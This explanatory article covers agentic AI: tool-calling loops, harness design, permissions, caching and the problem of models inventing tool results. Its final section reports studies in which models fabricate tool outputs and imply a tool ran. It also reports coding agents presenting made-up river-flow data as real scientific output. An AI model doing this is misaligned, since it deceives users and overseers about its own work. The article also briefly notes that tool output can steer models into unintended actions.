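# What "agentic" means in AI: tool-calling loops, chat answers and simulated tool use

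## Background: language models, chat and tools

In artificial intelligence, *agentic* describes systems that carry out tasks as well as produce text. Most systems now called agentic run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data protection authority, finds no universally accepted definition of the term and cites a February 2026 report by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, that lists around ten.

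A language model can name the capital of France from its *weights*, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and hold whatever the model retains of its training text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on how developers turn raw language models into usable ones, gives two harder requests. The first is "Who is the president today?" A model has trouble with this question because its training text ends at some date, but a single web search would fix that. The second is to move the research papers in a downloads folder to a different folder and put each paper's date in its file name. Better weights would not help with this request, because even a perfect description of the job would not move or rename the files.

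Tools close both gaps. A *tool call* is a structured request in which the model names a tool and its arguments for other software to carry out. The *tool result* is the text or data that comes back. The *harness* is the software that runs the calls, returns the results and controls when the process stops. A *tool-calling loop* is the cycle in which a model issues a tool call, receives the result and uses it to choose the next step. With the downloads folder, the model might list the files, open one to find its date, rename it and go on to the next.

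### Tokens, context and the chat format

A language model works on *tokens*, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. From a sequence of tokens it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens is the product of these single steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

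At each step, the model uses only its weights and the tokens so far. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once, and long tasks reach this limit because search results and file contents quickly add tokens. In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert points out that a model never literally connects to a tool. It produces tokens in the format of a request, and more tokens later appear in its context.

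A language model receives a chat as one long sequence of tokens. Code called the *chat template* joins the messages together, labels each one with its role and puts special marker tokens around it. The *system* role holds the developer's instructions and background information, such as the style to reply in or today's date. The *user* role holds what the person types, the *assistant* role holds the model's replies, and the *tool* role, in systems that have tools, holds the results of tool calls. The template ends with a marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there until it produces an end marker. The software then adds the next user message or tool result to the same sequence, and the model continues it again.

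### Training and inference

*Training* changes a model's weights. *Inference* means running the model with its weights fixed. An ordinary chat or tool-calling loop uses only inference. A tool result is added to the context, so it can affect what the model writes next, but it doesn't change the weights.

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token across a very large body of web text. This produces a *base model*, which continues documents and answers questions only incidentally. In an example from Lambert, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Its continuation began with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, responded to the same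 words with two sentences giving the president's name and dates in office.

*Supervised fine-tuning* accounts for much of that change. Developers train the model on example conversations with the same next-token objective, but usually apply it only to the replies, so that the model learns to answer users and not to write their questions. The datasets are far smaller than those used in pretraining. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard, used about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million.

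*Reinforcement learning* (RL) needs no written answer to copy. The model makes attempts, something scores them, and the update makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody can write a formula for qualities like helpfulness, so in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) the score comes from people, by a detour. They compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each reply $y$ a number $r(y)$ that fits those choices:

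$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. RL then trains the chat model to produce replies that score well. When a program can check the outcome, as with a sum or a software test, developers can use that check instead of the reward model.

Each round of RL training also includes inference, because the model has to attempt a task before the attempt can be scored. If the task involves a tool such as a mailbox, something has to act as the mailbox and respond to the model's calls during training.

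### Three meanings of "simulation"

People who write about language models and tools use "simulation" to mean three unrelated things, and can easily switch between them without noticing.

In an *invented result*, the model writes the tool result itself, and no tool has run. A language model generates likely next tokens, and in a transcript search results usually follow a search query, so the model is likely to write them unless something stops it. In *Toolformer*, a system from Meta (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), the software detected the token that comes just before a result, interrupted generation, ran the tool, inserted the response and let the model continue. Without the interruption, the model would have written a plausible result itself.

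A *simulated tool* is a program or second model that stands in for a real tool and returns plausible results. The results come from outside the model, but not from the service they appear to come from. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, was trained partly on mock versions of Gmail, Notion and Slack, according to Lambert. An email the model sends in the mock Gmail reaches nobody. A *sandbox*, by contrast, is an isolated computer environment where the model's commands really run without reaching outside systems, so a program that crashes there has actually crashed. The Kimi K3 team created more than 51 million sandboxes during training, so one model's training can involve both simulated tools and sandboxes.

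The remaining sense of "simulated" comes from a theory about what language models are. Pretraining text comes from countless writers, and a model that can continue all of it can continue text in the manner of any of them. On this view, the model simulates characters, and the helpful assistant in a chat window is one of them. Lambert's textbook describes an "assistant persona" that fine-tuning brings out, which is compatible with the theory but does not depend on it. Whether the theory is right has no bearing on whether a tool ran. Even if the assistant is a simulated character, a command it runs to delete a file on a real computer deletes the actual file.

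### A short history of tool use

Researchers were connecting neural networks to programs by about 2015, well before today's language models. The first system covered here that resembles a modern tool-calling loop is from December 2021. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary containing the question and the text of the current page, and had to respond with one of a few commands: run a search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. The software carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only memory of earlier steps. GPT-3 had not learned the command format in pretraining, so the team recorded about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. They also collected about 21,500 human comparisons of answers. Human judges preferred the best model's answers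 to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time.

A large enough model could pick up the pattern without any of that training. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022) put a handful of worked examples into the prompt of Google's PaLM-540B. Each example alternated between a written thought, an action such as a Wikipedia search, and the observation that came back. The team read transcripts by hand for questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Invented facts or reasoning made up 56% of the model's failures when it reasoned without lookups, and none when it used them. With lookups, however, useless search results caused 23% of the failures, and the share due to bad reasoning rose from 16% to 47%. Overall accuracy on these questions was slightly lower with lookups than without (27.4% against 29.4%), but on a fact-checking test it was higher (60.9% against 56.3%).

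ReAct's headline result was a gain of 34 percentage points over earlier trained systems in a text-based household game. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed performance on such tasks to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, not to the mixing of thought and action. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a planning method, but it does not undermine the Wikipedia result, where the improvement came from the retrieved text.

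Toolformer followed in February 2023 and could use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. It learned from its own trial calls, so it needed only a few human examples per tool. With 6.7 billion parameters (another word for weights), it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at filling in missing facts. But it did not run a tool-calling loop, because Schick and colleagues allowed at most one call per input. They worried that the model would otherwise keep calling tools and never produce an answer.

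ChatGPT launched in November 2022 as a language model without tools, and by Darous's account it gained web browsing in March 2023. That June, OpenAI announced in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) that outside developers could connect their own functions to its models. A developer described each function to the model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned for the purpose, and the model could respond with a function's name and arguments in a standard data format. For example, a request to email Anya about coffee became a call to a function named send_email, though the developer's code still had to send the email. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog note of the same day titled *OpenAI*, called this effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. OpenAI also warned that text in a tool's output could steer the model into unintended actions, and it advised developers to ask the user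 before the software sent an email or bought anything.

Every data source still needed its own connector, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered a common standard. A developer wraps a database or a service in a "server" once, and any AI application that follows the protocol can use it. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, added support to ChatGPT in June 2025. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) counted more than 10,000 active public servers that December, when the company gave the protocol to a fund under the Linux Foundation. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. The protocol is plainly no longer a niche format, but downloads are a poor measure of how many people use it because automated systems fetch the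 same package repeatedly.

Meanwhile, models had begun calling tools while reasoning. A *reasoning model* writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, could search or run code partway through that working and continue from the results. Lambert describes o3 as a substantial step-change in multi-step tool use. It used the idea behind ReAct, scaled up with reinforcement learning.

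In 2026 the most familiar examples are coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, which read files, edit them and run tests, making many tool calls between user messages. Other products search the web at length and write a report, operate a computer through its screen, or work inside office software. Honeycomb, whose product lets engineers query data about their running software, told the Model Context Protocol blog that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

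Lambert argues that "LLM" has come to mean the weights, the tools and the harness together, and one of the lecture's examples strongly supports this. In an experiment by the chip company NVIDIA, the same model scored 3.8% on a test of software repair in one harness and 34.6% in another, before any further training. The loops have also grown much longer. WebGPT was limited to 100 actions in testing, and Yao and colleagues found that more than seven steps did not improve ReAct's accuracy on the Wikipedia questions. A single practice run in Kimi K3's mock office can involve thousands of tool calls.

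## How a tool-calling loop runs

Suppose a customer types "Has order 4417 shipped? If not, cancel it." into an online shop's chat window. The shop's developer has given the model a `get_order` tool, which looks up an order in the shop's database, and a `cancel_order` tool, which cancels one. The model's weights contain no information about order 4417, and the right action depends on what the lookup returns, so the model can't finish the job in a single reply. The formats and rules below come from the documentation that OpenAI and Anthropic currently publish for developers. The two companies' versions differ mostly in the names they use.

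### What goes into the context

The harness starts by assembling a context from the developer's instructions, the tool definitions and the customer's message. A definition is a short piece of JSON, a standard text format for labelled data:

```json
{
  "name": "cancel_order",
  "description": "Cancel an order that has not shipped yet.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"order_id": {"type": "string"}},
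    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

`parameters` is a *schema*, a formal description of the arguments the tool accepts. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's servers put the tool definitions into the system message, in a syntax the model was trained on. The definitions take up context and are billed like any other input, and OpenAI suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 of them. Anthropic's servers also add a hidden prompt that enables tool use, which takes 286 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*.

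The model is given only a tool's name, description and result; the tool's code is not in the context. *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a tutorial on the blog Educated Guesswork, includes a temperature tool that isn't connected to a thermometer. Its code always returns 25, and the model reports that the room is at 25°C.

### From the question to the cancellation

The model now runs for the first time and generates a tool call, which in simplified form looks like this:

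```json
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "4417"}}
```

The model then generates its end marker. The software that serves the model stops generation there, as timkellogg.me's *Inner Loop Agents* explains, and separates the call from any ordinary text around it. The harness receives the call with an identifier attached. Nothing has accessed the shop's database yet.

*What Makes Modern Day LLMs Agentic* (Arora, 2025) shows the same steps in raw form. Arora asked Qwen3 0.6B, a very small open model, for the current temperature in Paris and printed the model's full input and output. Without tools, the model replied that it had no real-time weather data. When its prompt described two weather functions, it wrote a call to one of them as plain text between a pair of tags.

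In the shop, the harness reads the name `get_order`, finds the matching function and runs it with "4417". If the database is briefly down, the harness can return the failure as a tool result, with text such as "ConnectionError: order database unavailable", instead of crashing or giving up. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives almost the same example with a weather service, and its format has an `is_error` flag to mark such failures. The result also carries the call's identifier, which links it to the call. The harness adds the result to the end of the context and runs the model again on the whole sequence.

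Repeating a failed lookup is harmless, so the model writes the same call again. The database is back and returns `{"status": "packed", "shipped": false}`. On its third run, with that result in the context, the model writes a call to `cancel_order`. If the result had contained `"shipped": true`, the model would probably have written a plain answer instead, leaving the order unchanged. The harness runs the cancellation, which updates the database, and adds `{"status": "cancelled"}` to the context. On its fourth run, the model writes no call, only a sentence telling the customer that order 4417 had not shipped and is now cancelled. The harness displays the sentence and stops.

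Only the context passes from one run to the next, as Arora's demonstration happens to show. The model's call gave the location as "Paris", but Arora typed "Paris, France" when rebuilding the history by hand. In its next reasoning, the model wrote that it had used the function with "Paris, France", because the altered call was the only record of the call in its context.

The wording of a tool's result therefore matters. The Educated Guesswork tutorial also has a tool for turning on the heating, and an early version returned an empty string. Mistral Small, the tutorial's modest open model, called the tool and then told the user that it had no access to external tools or devices. When the tool was changed to return "The heat is now on", the model reported the result correctly. A stronger model would probably handle the empty string better, but it would still have no confirmation that the call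 had worked.

### The loop in ten lines

The whole procedure fits into a short program:

```
context = [instructions, tool_definitions, user_message]
for step in range(MAX_STEPS):
    reply = run_model(context)
    context.append(reply)
    if not reply.tool_calls:
        return reply.text
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        result = execute(call) if allowed(call) else "Error: not permitted"
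        context.append((call.id, result))
return "Stopped: step limit reached"
```

For order 4417, the outer loop runs four times. Only the third line involves the model, which produces only tokens there. The other nine lines are ordinary code that looks up functions, runs them and copies their output. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The functions' results are tokens that the model didn't write, and developers normally exclude them from what it learns to predict in training, as Lambert notes.

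A real harness is longer, but it can still be fairly short. The Educated Guesswork agent has under 350 lines of code, though it lacks proper error handling. Commercial harnesses add much more around the same core, including memory for long tasks and extra copies of the model working in parallel.

### Permissions

Every action goes through the harness, so the harness is the natural place to block one. The `allowed` check in the program above could let every lookup through and hold each cancellation until the customer clicks a button.

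The developer can also keep some arguments away from the model. OpenAI advises against asking the model to fill in a value that the code already has. If the customer has already chosen an order from a menu, the refund function can take no arguments and the code can supply the order number. This suggests that the shop's harness should attach the logged-in customer's account number to every lookup, so that the model can't fetch another customer's order, whatever it writes in the call.

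Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses both instructions and a sandbox to limit what the agent does. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the context includes a message about which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access and when to ask the user before running a command. This message can make a forbidden command less likely but can't block it. The sandbox enforces limits, but only on the tool that runs commands. Tools that the user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits, so a user who adds one also relies on whoever wrote it.

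### Schemas and constrained decoding

Ordinary code is unforgiving about formats. A booking function that expects the number 2 may fail if the model writes "two", and a missing field can break it as well. Both companies offer a *strict mode* that rules out such errors while the model is generating. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* explains that the company's software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are valid, and uses it to restrict the choice of each token. This is *constrained decoding*. If $V_t$ is the set of tokens that the grammar permits at step $t$, the usual way to do it is to set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the rest:

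$$P'(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\begin{cases}\dfrac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{v\in V_t}P(v\mid x_{<t})} & \text{if } x_t\in V_t\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before step $t$. In a call to `cancel_order`, the schema defines the order number as a string, so once the model has written the field's name and a colon, the value must begin with a quotation mark. Anthropic also guarantees that the model will name a real tool. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* warns that without strict mode, the model sometimes adds parameters that aren't in the schema or picks values outside a fixed list.

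Strict mode guarantees that a call matches its schema, but not that its values are correct. For example, "4471" and "4417" are both valid strings, so the model could still cancel the wrong order. Missing information can also lead to a call that fits the schema but contains a guessed value. Educated Guesswork describes asking Mistral Small for the current temperature without naming a room. The model sometimes asked which room and sometimes filled in "living room". Anthropic gives a similar example in which a user asks about the weather without naming a place and the model makes a call for New York.

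A careful schema can prevent some mistakes. OpenAI's example is a light switch with separate true-or-false arguments for "on" and "off", which allows a call that sets both to true. A single argument with two permitted values rules out that contradiction.

### Several calls at once

A model can put more than one call in a single reply. If the customer had asked about orders 4417 and 4418, the model could have requested both lookups together and saved a run. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* leaves the order of execution to the developer's code, which may run the calls at the same time or one after another. The code must return one result for every call, even a call it decides not to execute. It should send all the results back in a single message. Anthropic warns that splitting them up makes the model less likely to make parallel calls later, because it continues the pattern set by earlier messages.

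"If not, cancel it" is poorly suited to parallel calls because the cancellation depends on the lookup. Claude normally issues dependent calls in separate turns, but Anthropic says it occasionally issues them together. In that case, Anthropic advises running the whole batch anyway and returning an error for any call that fails because something it needed wasn't ready. That works when the second call does fail, as when a program tries to read a file that doesn't exist yet. It would not protect order 4417, because a cancellation can succeed even if no one has read the lookup result. Running the two calls in sequence wouldn't help either, since the model has already written both. The shop would do better to make `cancel_order` itself reject orders that have shipped. Both companies also let developers turn off parallel calls, which means more runs.

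OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a feature that also saves runs by having the model write a small JavaScript program, with loops and conditions, that calls the tools. For the shop, the program could look up the order and cancel it if the `shipped` field was false. The program would check the condition without another run of the model, and the lookup's result might never enter the context. This is quick and cheap, but the program only handles the cases the model wrote code for. An unexpected status such as "awaiting customs" would be handled by whatever code it happened to reach.

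### When the loop stops

The loop normally ends when the model replies without calling a tool. That reply may be an answer or, as Bolin points out, a question for the user.

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven reasons why generation can stop, and a harness has to tell them apart. A reply can reach its length limit halfway through a tool call, leaving a fragment that the harness can't run. Repeating the request with a higher limit fixes this. Generation can also end because the context window fills up or a safety filter stops it. According to Anthropic, when a reply includes text introducing a tool call but not the call itself, its coding agent, Claude Code, requests the missing call up to two more times and then ends the turn.

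Other limits come from the harness alone. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, lets a developer cap the number of turns or the total tokens. Its loop can also stop because someone cancelled it or because Strands Agents interrupted the run for human input. Caps matter because a model can repeat a failing call. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude typically tries to correct an invalid call two or three times before apologizing to the user, but this behavior is less reliable than a fixed cap.

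A loop can end normally without finishing the job. In another Educated Guesswork trial, the instruction was to check the living room and turn on the heat if it was under 40°C. Mistral Small read the temperature, got 25, and replied that it couldn't control physical devices, even though the heating tool was in its context. The reply contained no tool call, so the harness treated it as the final answer. Adding "use the right tool" to the instruction got the heating on.

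### Whose computer runs the loop

The shop runs the loop in its own code, and the model's provider only generates the replies. This arrangement is called an *outer loop*. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool use on its platform involves tools that developers define and run themselves, which makes sense, since only the shop, for example, can access its own database.

With an *inner loop*, the provider runs the tools too. Anthropic does this for tools such as web search, web page fetching and code execution. If the customer asked whether a postal strike might delay a parcel, one request from the shop could set off several searches on Anthropic's servers before any response came back. The default limit is ten rounds per request. If the model is still working then, Anthropic returns a response marked as paused, and the shop's code sends it back so the model can continue.

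Claude can call a web search and one of the shop's own tools in the same reply. Anthropic's servers then hand control to the shop first, and run the search after the shop has returned its tool's result.

According to timkellogg.me, the most compelling reason for inner loops was that the model could use tools while reasoning, as OpenAI's o3 did. An outer loop can now do much the same. OpenAI requires developers who use its reasoning models to send the model's reasoning back with each tool result, and Codex does so in encrypted form, so the next run continues where the last one stopped. Lambert says most systems keep the reasoning between calls within a turn but, to save money, delete it when the user sends a new message.

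The remaining difference is mostly one of control. In an outer loop, the developer's code can inspect each call before it runs, whereas in an inner loop, a search has usually already run by the time the developer's code receives a record of it. The post treats the loop's location as less important than whether the model was trained with the tools, since the tools seldom run on the same machine as the model anyway. This seems right for the model's behavior, because the same kinds of tokens enter its context either way.

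### The cost of resending the history

The model keeps nothing between runs, so each run has to start from the full context. Because that context gets longer with each call, the total input grows faster than the number of calls.

Take a loop that begins with a prompt of 2,000 tokens, definitions included. Each call and its result add 1,000 tokens, and the model makes 20 calls, one at a time, before it answers. That takes 21 runs, one for each call and one for the answer. The first run processes 2,000 input tokens, the second 3,000, and so on up to 22,000 for the last. With a starting prompt of $p$ tokens, $a$ tokens added per call and $n$ calls, the total is

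$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}(p+ka)=(n+1)\,p+a\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

This loop uses $21\times 2{,}000+1{,}000\times 210=252{,}000$ input tokens, more than eleven times the length of the final context. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls.

*Prompt caching* removes most of the repeated work. When a model processes a token, it computes intermediate values that it also needs for processing later tokens. The provider can store these values and reuse them if the next request starts with exactly the same tokens. In a tool-calling loop it nearly always does, because the harness only adds to the end of the previous request.

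For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI currently charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store tokens and 0.1 times the normal price to reuse them. With perfect caching, the loop above stores 22,000 tokens once and reuses a total of 230,000 tokens, counting repeats. This costs as much as $22{,}000\times1.25+230{,}000\times0.1=50{,}500$ full-price tokens, a fifth of the uncached figure. On GPT-6.2 Astra and a few other recent models, the reuse rate is 0.05, which lowers the total to 39,000. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the same two reuse rates, and the lower one applies to Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

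| Calls | Model runs | Last context | Input tokens without caching | Full-price equivalent with caching (reuse at 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7,000 | 27,000 | 10,750 |
| 20 | 21 | 22,000 | 252,000 | 50,500 |
| 100 | 101 | 102,000 | 5,252,000 | 642,500 |

With caching, the number of tokens the model has to process afresh grows linearly with the number of calls rather than quadratically. Bolin writes the same of the cost of running the model, but the bill grows faster than that, because the charge for reusing cached tokens still grows with the square of the number of calls. Even with perfect caching, 100 calls cost almost 13 times as much as 20, and reuse makes up 80% of the bill for 100 calls.

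Caching is also easy to break, because a change near the start of the context forces the model to process everything after it again. Codex once had a bug that listed outside tools in an inconsistent order, and each change in order made the model reprocess the conversation. To avoid this problem when a setting changes partway through a task, Codex adds a message at the end and leaves the earlier text alone. Stored values also expire. OpenAI keeps them for at least 30 minutes by default, while Anthropic keeps them for five minutes by default and charges more for an hour. A loop that waits for a human to approve a cancellation can easily take longer than five minutes.

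Even with caching, the harness can still send the whole history over the network with each request. Codex still did this in January 2026, partly so that OpenAI wouldn't have to store the conversations of customers who had opted out of data retention. By July, ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop* was describing persistent connections between the harness and OpenAI's servers, with the servers converting only the new part of each request into tokens.

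Because the context window is limited, the harness can apply *compaction* when a conversation passes a set length, replacing the history with something shorter. In early versions of Codex, the user typed a command and the model wrote a summary to replace the conversation. Codex now does this automatically through a dedicated OpenAI service, which returns a shorter list of items, including an encrypted record that only OpenAI's servers can read. Compaction changes the earlier text, so it also invalidates much of the cache. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* recommends switching models at that point, since the user has to pay to rebuild the cache anyway. The greater risk is losing details. If a summary of many customer requests omits the cancellation of order 4417, the model can recover that fact only by calling `get_order` again.

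## What a returned result adds that an invented one cannot

Suppose the harness in the online shop had failed to stop the model after its call to `get_order`. The model would have kept writing, and its next tokens might well have been `{"status": "packed", "shipped": false}`, exactly what the real database returned for order 4417. But if the parcel had left that morning, the database would have returned `"shipped": true`, while the model would have been just as likely to write the same text.

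### Evidence and computation

Information theory has a measure for this difference. Let $W$ be the unknown fact, here whether the order has shipped, and let $c$ stand for everything the model has to go on, meaning its weights and its context. The *entropy* $H(W\mid c)$ is the remaining uncertainty about $W$, in bits. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which a further item $X$ reduces that uncertainty:

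$$I(W;X\mid c)=H(W\mid c)-H(W\mid X,c)$$

An invented result is a random draw from the model's own probabilities. The weights and context fix those probabilities completely, and the random numbers used for the draw have nothing to do with the parcel. A returned result comes from a database that changes when a parcel leaves. So

$$I(W;X_{\text{invented}}\mid c)=0,\qquad I(W;X_{\text{returned}}\mid c)>0$$

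as long as the tool works at all. If "shipped" and "not shipped" are equally likely beforehand, a lookup that is always right supplies one full bit. A lookup that is wrong 5% of the time, in either direction, supplies about 0.71 bits. One that is wrong half the time supplies none.

An invented result adds no information only if the model's weights count as already known. A person who asks a model for the capital of Australia does learn something from the reply, because pretraining put the fact into the weights and the person can't read them.

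Yet models do better on many problems when they write out intermediate results first. Multiplying 48 by 73 is easier after writing down 48 × 70 = 3,360 and 48 × 3 = 144, which add up to 3,504. The question already determines the product, so by the formula the intermediate lines supply zero bits. But the formula assumes a reasoner that has already worked out everything its information implies. A language model hasn't, because it does a limited amount of computation per token. Writing gives it more steps and a place to keep partial answers.

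Written reasoning can help models substantially. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested models on multi-step tasks with tools that sometimes failed. When the researchers removed the models' written reasoning, the share of runs that ended in a confident wrong answer rose by 8.3 percentage points. The reasoning helped the models make better use of the information they had, but it could not supply the contents of a file they had failed to open.

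Tools differ in the same way. A calculator's output follows from its input, so it supplies reliable computation but, strictly speaking, no new evidence about the world. A database lookup mostly supplies new evidence and does little computation. Running a program's tests falls in between, because the outcome depends partly on code the model can read and partly on installed versions and settings that it can't.

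### The prize and the frog

An invented result can be worse than no result, because the model may go on to treat it as a finding. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, explains this mistake with a small game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns to predict the expert's games from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

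The prize's location is $\Theta$ and the opened box is $A$. When the model only watches the expert, it correctly gives each box a probability of one half and, once the expert opens one, correctly predicts a prize.

Now the model plays. It has no information about the boxes, so it samples from its own predictions and happens to pick box 2. If it then processes this choice as it would the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

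$$P(\Theta=2\mid A=2)=\frac{P(A=2\mid \Theta=2)\,P(\Theta=2)}{\sum_{\theta}P(A=2\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}=\frac{1\times\frac12}{0\times\frac12+1\times\frac12}=1$$

The model now predicts a prize with certainty, and it would have done the same after picking box 1. It is treating its own action as evidence about the world, which Ortega and colleagues call *self-delusion*. The expert's choice was evidence because the expert's knowledge caused it, but no such knowledge caused the model's choice.

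The correct calculation treats the choice as an *intervention*, written $do(A=2)$. An intervention cuts the link between the prize's location and the choice, so the location keeps its original odds:

$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(A=2))=\sum_{\theta}P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,A=2)\,P(\theta)=0\times\tfrac12+1\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12$$

Then the box opens, and there is a frog in it. The same method gives

$$P(\Theta=1\mid do(A=2),\text{frog})=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1$$

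The prize is in box 1, and a second try there succeeds. Looking in the box supplied one bit of information. The deluded calculation can't use that bit because it gave the frog a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule now requires dividing zero by zero.

The expert in this game never makes a mistake, but the same problem occurs with an expert who does. Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert plays the best machine in 60% of rounds and each of the others in 10%. A model that treated its own past choices as if they were the expert's settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of those runs, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and collected five payouts. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it was playing mostly the best machine by the end of all three runs.

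Under the deluded calculation, playing machine 3 multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other machine, by $0.6/0.1=6$. Getting no payout multiplies them by $0.25/0.75=1/3$. Each losing round therefore doubles the odds, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 and can get stuck playing it.

In a language model, actions and observations are both tokens in one sequence. A programmer who writes "the bug is in the date parser" has usually looked at the code. A model can write the same sentence because it is a likely continuation, and its context then contains what reads like a report from someone who looked. An invented tool result is worse because it appears where the model has been trained to treat text as facts from outside. Ortega and colleagues expect little distortion when the real observations are informative enough to settle the question the model is uncertain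 about. That suggests this kind of delusion is most dangerous early in a task, before the first useful lookup.

The proposed remedy is a training scheme with two signals. For observations, the model learns to predict what actually happened (*factual teaching*). For actions, the model assigns probabilities to the expert's next move, then makes its own move, which goes into the history. The expert, who can see the hidden fact, reveals what the right move would have been, and the update makes that move more likely (*counterfactual teaching*). The model makes its own moves without access to the hidden fact, so it learns not to infer anything from them.

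However, the scheme needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model just did, and recorded demonstrations can't provide that. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next, and a continuation borrowed from another recording may come from a game with the prize elsewhere. More recordings don't fix this, and Ortega and colleagues left the offline case as an open problem. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts avoids part of this problem, because each attempt contains the model's own actions followed by their actual effects.

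### Invented results in practice

The mathematics describes an idealized predictor. How often real models invent results depends heavily on what the harness lets them do.

Early ReAct-style systems were especially prone to inventing tool results, because their plain-text format didn't make the model stop after an action and wait for the real observation. Developers therefore set a *stop sequence*, a string such as "Observation:" that makes the software stop generating text as soon as the model writes it.

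*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often models report tool results when no tool has run. It tested thirteen models, mostly from 2023 to 2025, in the same ReAct-style loop with calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In a set of runs that covered all thirteen, the share of runs with invented results ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. These figures are lower bounds because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged.

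The harness seems to have caused most of the missing tool calls. The nine proprietary models produced 469 runs without any executed call, and in 462 of them the model had written an action and a final answer in the same response. The harness checked for a final answer first, so it ended the run without executing the action. A stop sequence at "Observation:" would not catch a model that skips straight from action to answer, so a harness like this should also run any action it finds before it accepts an answer. Qwen2.5-14B, another open model, made tool calls in 61% of runs in this loop and in 93.5% with its built-in function-calling format.

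Invented results can also score well on a crude test. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 94% of the baseline runs that Gurram could check. It still scored 63.4% under a rule that looked for words from a reference text, because an invented weather report still names the right city. Its score fell to 5.6% under a rule that compared its calls and answers with what the tools would have returned.

Current harnesses stop the model after each call, but a model can still claim to have used a tool that doesn't exist. Anthropic tested this for the June 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5, using 500 prompts that asked a model to run code, read a file or query a database when it had no tools. In 13% of cases, Mythos 5 made up a tool's output and led the user to believe the tool had run. The rate was 5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 11% for Opus 4.7 and about 15% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes Mythos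 5's higher rate to a general inclination to attempt an answer, which also improved its score on factual questions.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's earlier report on Mythos Preview, gives a far worse figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which invented results on 74% of these prompts. It says earlier models often did this by writing a complete fake tool call and result, as if a shell or database had responded. Anthropic built the test from prompts on which Opus 4.6 had already failed, which inflates the 74% considerably and means it can't be compared with other models' figures. None of these percentages shows how often models invent results in everyday use, because the prompts were chosen to be difficult.

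A model with working tools can still invent its evidence by running a program that outputs made-up data. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *KISS*, asked coding agents to simulate river flow with two established scientific models, a job with 14 stages of data preparation and checking. Without a set of validated procedures, Kimi Coding and Qwen3 Coder+ generated artificial flow data and presented them as the scientific model's output. When a program prints invented numbers, the tool result is real, but it carries no information about the river, because the numbers would have been the same whatever the river's actual flow.

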